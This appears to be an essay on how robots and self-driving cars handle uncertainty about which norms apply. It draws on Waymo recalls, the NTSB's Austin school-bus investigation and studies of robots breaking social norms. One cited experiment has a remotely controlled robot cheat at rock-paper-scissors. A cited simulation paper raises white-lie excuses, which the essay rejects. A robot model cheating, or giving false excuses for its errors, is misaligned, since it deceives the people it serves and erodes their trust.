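Slowing down gives a robot more time to look, and halving its speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter. But slowing down doesn't help if the robot shouldn't be going there at all. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a recall Waymo filed in May 2026 because its cars might slow but not stop when they detected a potentially impassable flooded lane on a faster road. A car that did this could drive into standing water and lose control.

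Obeying the strictest norm works well when the candidate norms differ only in strictness. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The rule fails when one norm requires an action that another forbids. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) argue in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* that a robot should sometimes break a moderate prohibition to comply with a strong prescription, as when someone lies to save a life. They also note that prohibitions rule out actions without indicating what to do instead. A robot that obeys every prohibition that might apply can therefore end up doing nothing, just as it would under the stopping fallback.

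In *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues simulated software agents that decided whether to answer phone calls in places such as meetings and libraries. Agents that deferred too much, by giving extra weight to the people nearby, learned to ignore calls they should have answered. The average satisfaction score across everyone involved then fell below zero.

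No fallback is safe everywhere, because even stopping and withdrawing are forbidden in some settings. The robot must therefore know something about its surroundings before it can choose a fallback, but it does not need a full description of the setting. Even if its setting detector is completely wrong, it can use its distance sensors to check whether anyone is touching it or behind it, and whether it is blocking a door.

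The right fallback can also change within seconds. Suppose the robot is in a doorway and there is a 20% chance that moving would trap someone's foot, which carries a penalty of 100. Each second in the doorway adds a penalty of 1. Moving at once has an expected penalty of 20. If looking for five seconds cuts the chance to 2%, the expected penalty falls to 5 + 2 = 7. If another five seconds cuts it only to 1%, the total rises to 11, so the robot should look for five seconds and then move. If a resuscitation team is waiting and each second adds a penalty of 10, looking for five seconds brings the total to 52, so the robot should move at once.

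### Restoring the right norms

Once the robot has limited the harm, it has to find out what setting it is in. A smoothed detector can take several observations to correct a wrong label, so the robot may do better to discard its old estimate and start again with every setting equally likely. Since most alarms are false, it should first confirm the alarm with a second look, or it will keep discarding correct estimates.

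People usually complain about one norm at a time, but a wrong label for the setting can affect many norms. If a nurse tells the robot to be quiet and it only switches on the quiet norm, it may still have the room labeled "corridor". It will then lower its voice but still read out a test result in front of visitors. The robot should treat the complaint as evidence about the setting and reload every norm that depends on it.

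To recover from a missed norm, a robot may have to apply the correct norms to recent events as well as to its present situation. Suppose it mistakes an infectious patient's room for a storeroom and leaves without disinfecting itself. It then correctly identifies the corridor, whose norms don't cover disinfection. It must go back through its log and apply the correct norms to find that it has to disinfect itself now and tell staff which rooms it has visited since leaving the patient's room.

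The timing of the switch also matters. A robot that is lowering a full tray when it discovers it is in the wrong room should finish lowering the tray before leaving.

If the robot can't identify the setting itself, it can ask a person. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) lists the conditions that must hold for remote staff to help a driverless car. The car must notice that it is in an unusual situation and reduce the immediate risk. It must be able to reach someone, and a skilled person must be free. That person must understand the scene and have the authority to act, or be able to pass the problem to someone who does.

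### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was daylight, and the weather was clear. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

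The Waymo car sent a question to a remote agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed the bus, the agent answered "No". The Waymo car drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

The car had activated the right norm and behaved correctly until it received the answer. Its request for help then turned the norm off too early, which counts as a missed activation.

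The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. School Bus Fleet published an article in March titled *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), but the article describes the investigation as ongoing. The NTSB later added another Austin incident, from March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. In November, Bot Mutiny reported that the agency was still investigating. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

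The question's wording may have contributed. It combines two questions, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. It is also a factual question that leaves out how the car will use the answer. An agent who read "May I drive past this bus while children are boarding?" might have looked longer.

What the agent could see is not public. *Remote Back Seat Operators* raises the possibility that a slow connection delivered an outdated picture. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the bus was standing still with its arms out. Waymo reported a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for US agents, although a bad connection could be much slower. Flashing lights are a more plausible source of confusion, since a still image can catch them while they are dark. According to School Bus Fleet, Waymo said it was working with the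 school district to test the buses' lighting patterns.

The other drivers may also have misled the agent. Four vehicles had passed the bus before the answer came, which would normally suggest that the bus's signals were off. This is much weaker evidence in Austin, where the school district reported thousands of illegal passes of school buses in the 2025–2026 school year, mostly by human drivers. The NTSB's account does not indicate whether the agent noticed the other vehicles.

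The agent's power to release the car matters most, because people will always give some wrong answers. Suppose the car is 90% sure that the signals are active, and agents answer correctly 95% of the time whatever the truth is. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is still

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 32%.

If driving past boarding children is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait unless the probability that children are boarding is below about 0.1%. A "No" from the agent would justify driving on only if the agent were wrong less than once in 9,000 answers. Even if the car had initially put the probability at 50%, there would still be a 5% chance that children were boarding after a "No".

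In its letter, Waymo said that its software can reject an agent's advice. Koopman says this apparently doesn't work for school buses. This may be because the car can check a suggested route against its sensors, but an agent's answer about the signals replaces the judgment the car would use to check it. In a safer design, a "Yes" would immediately hold the car in place, while a "No" would release it only after the stop arms had folded in or the bus had driven away. If neither happened for several minutes, the car could pass the case to a more senior agent.

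Asking people can also fail because too many robots ask at once. During the San Francisco outage, Waymo's cars sometimes requested confirmation before crossing a dark intersection, and the requests piled up, causing delays that added to the congestion. In February 2026, the company had about 70 agents on duty at a time for more than 3,000 cars. If each car sends one request an hour and each request takes an agent 30 seconds, 25 agents can handle 3,000 cars. But if 500 cars at dark signals each send a request every two minutes, they need 125 agents, and with only 70 on duty the queue keeps growing. A robot's fallback while it waits therefore has to be tolerable for much longer than an answer usually takes.

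### Repairing relations with people

How much repair is needed depends partly on which norm the robot broke. In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020), 80 people each played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot that an experimenter controlled from another room. Depending on the group, the robot responded to its first two losses after round ten by changing its gesture to win, cursing, insulting the player or, as a control, stretching its hand.

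People reacted far more emotionally to all three breaches than to the stretching. They were mostly amused when the robot insulted them or cursed in front of them. The cheating drew more anger, confusion and surprise, and people rated the cheating robot as less fair than the others.

They also talked to it more. If a player's words were spread evenly over the game, two of the 30 rounds would contain 6.7% of them. Players said 6.5% of their words in those two rounds with the stretching robot, 10.1% with the cursing robot, 15.1% with the insulting robot and 35.5% with the cheating robot. The difference between cheating and insulting could be due to chance.

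After the game, only the cheating group was significantly more likely than the control group to describe the robot as having intentions or desires. This could make some activation errors harder to repair. A hospital robot that misses the queuing norm and enters the elevator first gains an unfair advantage over the people waiting, as the cheating robot did in the game. If those people assume it cut in on purpose, they may not believe that a sensor failed.

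These participants were mostly young adults playing a game with nothing at stake. In a competitive scavenger hunt, a robot's breaches did more damage. *The Impact of Social Norm Violations on Participants’ Perception of and Trust* (Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) compared people whose robot cheated and made loud noises, among other things, with people whose robot behaved properly. The breaches worsened people's attitudes, and the two groups differed significantly in trust, enjoyment and discomfort. The loud noises are similar to the hospital robot's chime, but because the robot broke several norms, we can't tell from this comparison how much harm the noise did by itself.

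The robot in the rock-paper-scissors study went back to normal play without apologizing, so the experiment doesn't show what an apology would have achieved. Apologies, explanations and promises may work differently, because an apology acknowledges that the norm applied, an explanation gives the cause, and a promise concerns future behavior.

The true explanation depends on the error. A robot that deliberately chimed because a drug was urgent can give a reason that people may accept. A robot that missed the quiet norm can give only a cause, such as a dark room. A robot that sounded a siren for a fire on television acted on a false reason. The robot rarely knows at the bedside which of these happened, so a detailed explanation could be wrong and require a second apology. It would be safer for the robot to apologize briefly, in text if someone is asleep, and for staff to explain later.

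Ajmeri and colleagues argue that people may excuse a norm violation if they learn the circumstances behind it. For example, if Alice takes a call during a meeting and then says that the caller was her sick father, her colleagues may excuse her. In their phone simulation, with up to 1,000 agents, some agents told those affected why they had answered or ignored a call, for example by revealing who was calling and how urgent it was. In the large, dense network, 83.2% of agents regarded the others' actions as acceptable with such disclosure, compared with 63.5% when agents learned only from approval and disapproval, and 52.7% when they followed fixed norms.

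This result follows partly from the simulation's design. When neighbors learn the circumstances, they judge the call by what they would have done, so a neighbor can gain a point instead of losing one when someone answers a call in a meeting. Real people may understand the reason and still be annoyed, particularly after several calls in one morning.

Revealing the circumstances of a violation can also break another norm. "I chimed because the patient next door has had a heart attack" may calm one patient but exposes another's condition. "I had an urgent delivery" would also be true and would reveal much less. The simulated agents always disclosed their circumstances, and Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that a real agent should choose what to reveal. They also raise the possibility of white lies, such as saying that a son is in the hospital when he is in drug rehabilitation. Lying seems a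 poor idea for a robot, because a patient who discovers one false excuse has reason to doubt later ones.

Promising not to repeat a mistake is risky because the people affected can check whether the robot keeps its promise. Suppose a robot visits 40 sleeping patients a night and misses the quiet norm on 1% of visits. An update that halves this rate still leaves one miss every five nights on average, so a robot that promised it would never happen again will break that promise within a week or so. It could truthfully say, "This should now happen about half as often," although that is less comforting.

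Despite Waymo's confidence in its software fix, its cars in Austin passed more school buses in December and January, according to Talk1370. Waymo refused a suspension that would have covered only student pickup and drop-off times. The suspension would have protected the children at those times whether or not the fix worked, and the school district could easily have checked that Waymo was complying.

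Who apologizes also matters. Koopman points out that someone who phones a friend for advice remains accountable for the decision, whereas a machine cannot be accountable. A robot's apology may ease an awkward moment, but a patient with a serious complaint needs an answer from the hospital or the manufacturer, which can change the robot or pay for the damage.

### Correcting the activation condition

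An engineer can correct a norm's activation condition by narrowing or widening it. If the norm activated where it did not apply, the condition needs another requirement, so "in a patient's room" becomes "in a patient's room where someone is asleep". If the robot missed the norm, the condition needs an alternative or one fewer requirement. For example, "someone is asleep" might become "someone is asleep or sedated".

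A norm's conditions often grow more detailed through exceptions. Malle and colleagues give the example of a nurse-assistant robot that starts with a norm to be quiet in patients' rooms. It later learns to answer patients' questions and to announce itself when it delivers medication. The three norms seem to conflict until the robot treats each case as a separate variant of being in the room. People can also learn exceptions when someone reveals the circumstances of an action. Alice's colleagues may learn from her remark that people should ignore calls in meetings unless the calls are urgent.

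The condition isn't always what needs correcting. Malle and colleagues propose a training game in which a robot suggests actions in a described or virtual scene and people respond. They distinguish three mistakes, each with its own correction:

| Mistake | What the teacher might say | What the robot changes |
|---|---|---|
| It misidentifies the setting | "No, we aren't in the patient room" | The label, and the features it associates with it |
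| It activates too few norms | "Here, you also have to…" | The set of norms for that setting |
| It gives a norm the wrong strength | "It's more important to…" | The strength, while keeping both norms |

Spurious and stale activations have no row of their own, but they would mostly belong in the first row because the robot has confused two settings or two variants of the same setting. A teacher who supplies only the right label fixes the current case, but the robot may confuse the same settings again unless it also learns which features distinguish them.

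The game also helps the robot learn prohibitions, which are hard to learn by watching because people who follow a prohibition seldom show what happens when someone breaks it. In a virtual ward, the robot can propose forbidden actions and receive corrections without waking real patients.

A robot can easily generalize too far from a single correction. Suppose it is silent in a room at three in the afternoon, and a nurse tells it that it can make noise. The patient is awake, but the lights and television are also on, and a nurse is present. If the robot concludes that the quiet norm doesn't apply whenever a nurse is present, it will chime the next time a nurse checks on a sleeping patient.

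More examples rule out the wrong explanations, but slowly. Suppose ten features could each explain the correction, only one is right, and each new case rules out half of the wrong ones on average. About one wrong explanation would remain after three cases, and about 0.3 after five. Five cases are too many if each involves waking a patient. The robot could settle the matter at once by asking the nurse, "Is that because he's awake?"

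Feedback is also one-sided, because patients complain when a chime wakes them but few people notice when a robot is needlessly silent. Suppose a robot makes 20 errors of each kind, and people report half of the chimes but only 5% of the silences. It receives ten complaints about noise and one about silence. If it adjusts its conditions to reduce complaints, it will become steadily quieter until it startles people in the corridor. A designer who knows the reporting rates can divide the complaint counts by them to recover the 20 errors of each kind, but estimating the rates requires someone to observe a sample of visits.

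People's corrections are sometimes wrong. If Waymo used its agents' answers to train its cars, the "No" from Michigan would teach the cars that a bus with its stop arms out has no active signals. A system that learns from such answers should compare them with what happened next, such as the arms folding in a minute later.

Before releasing a new condition, an engineer can run it on recorded cases. Suppose it changes the outcome in 60 of 1,000 past visits, and nurses judge 50 of those changes to be improvements and ten to be mistakes. The engineer can then use the ten mistakes to find where the new condition overcorrects. A manufacturer can also limit a correction to the ward that asked for it until other wards confirm it, since a norm about noise in a maternity unit may not suit intensive care.

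A broad correction can make sense as a temporary measure. According to the NHTSA, Waymo found that its cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed, so it restricted freeway driving while it developed software to recognize such zones. The NHTSA also records that Waymo responded to the flooding fault by tightening the weather limits on its service and updating its maps. Both measures kept cars off many roads that would have been safe, but Waymo could apply them without an exact description of a construction zone or a flooded lane.

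Loosening a condition too broadly is more dangerous than tightening it. Smart Cities Dive reports that after the San Francisco outage, Waymo announced an update that would let its cars cross intersections with dark signals "more decisively". This should reduce the backlog of requests in the next outage. But police officers were directing traffic at some of those intersections, and a car that treats every dark signal as a four-way stop could drive on when an officer is signaling it to wait.
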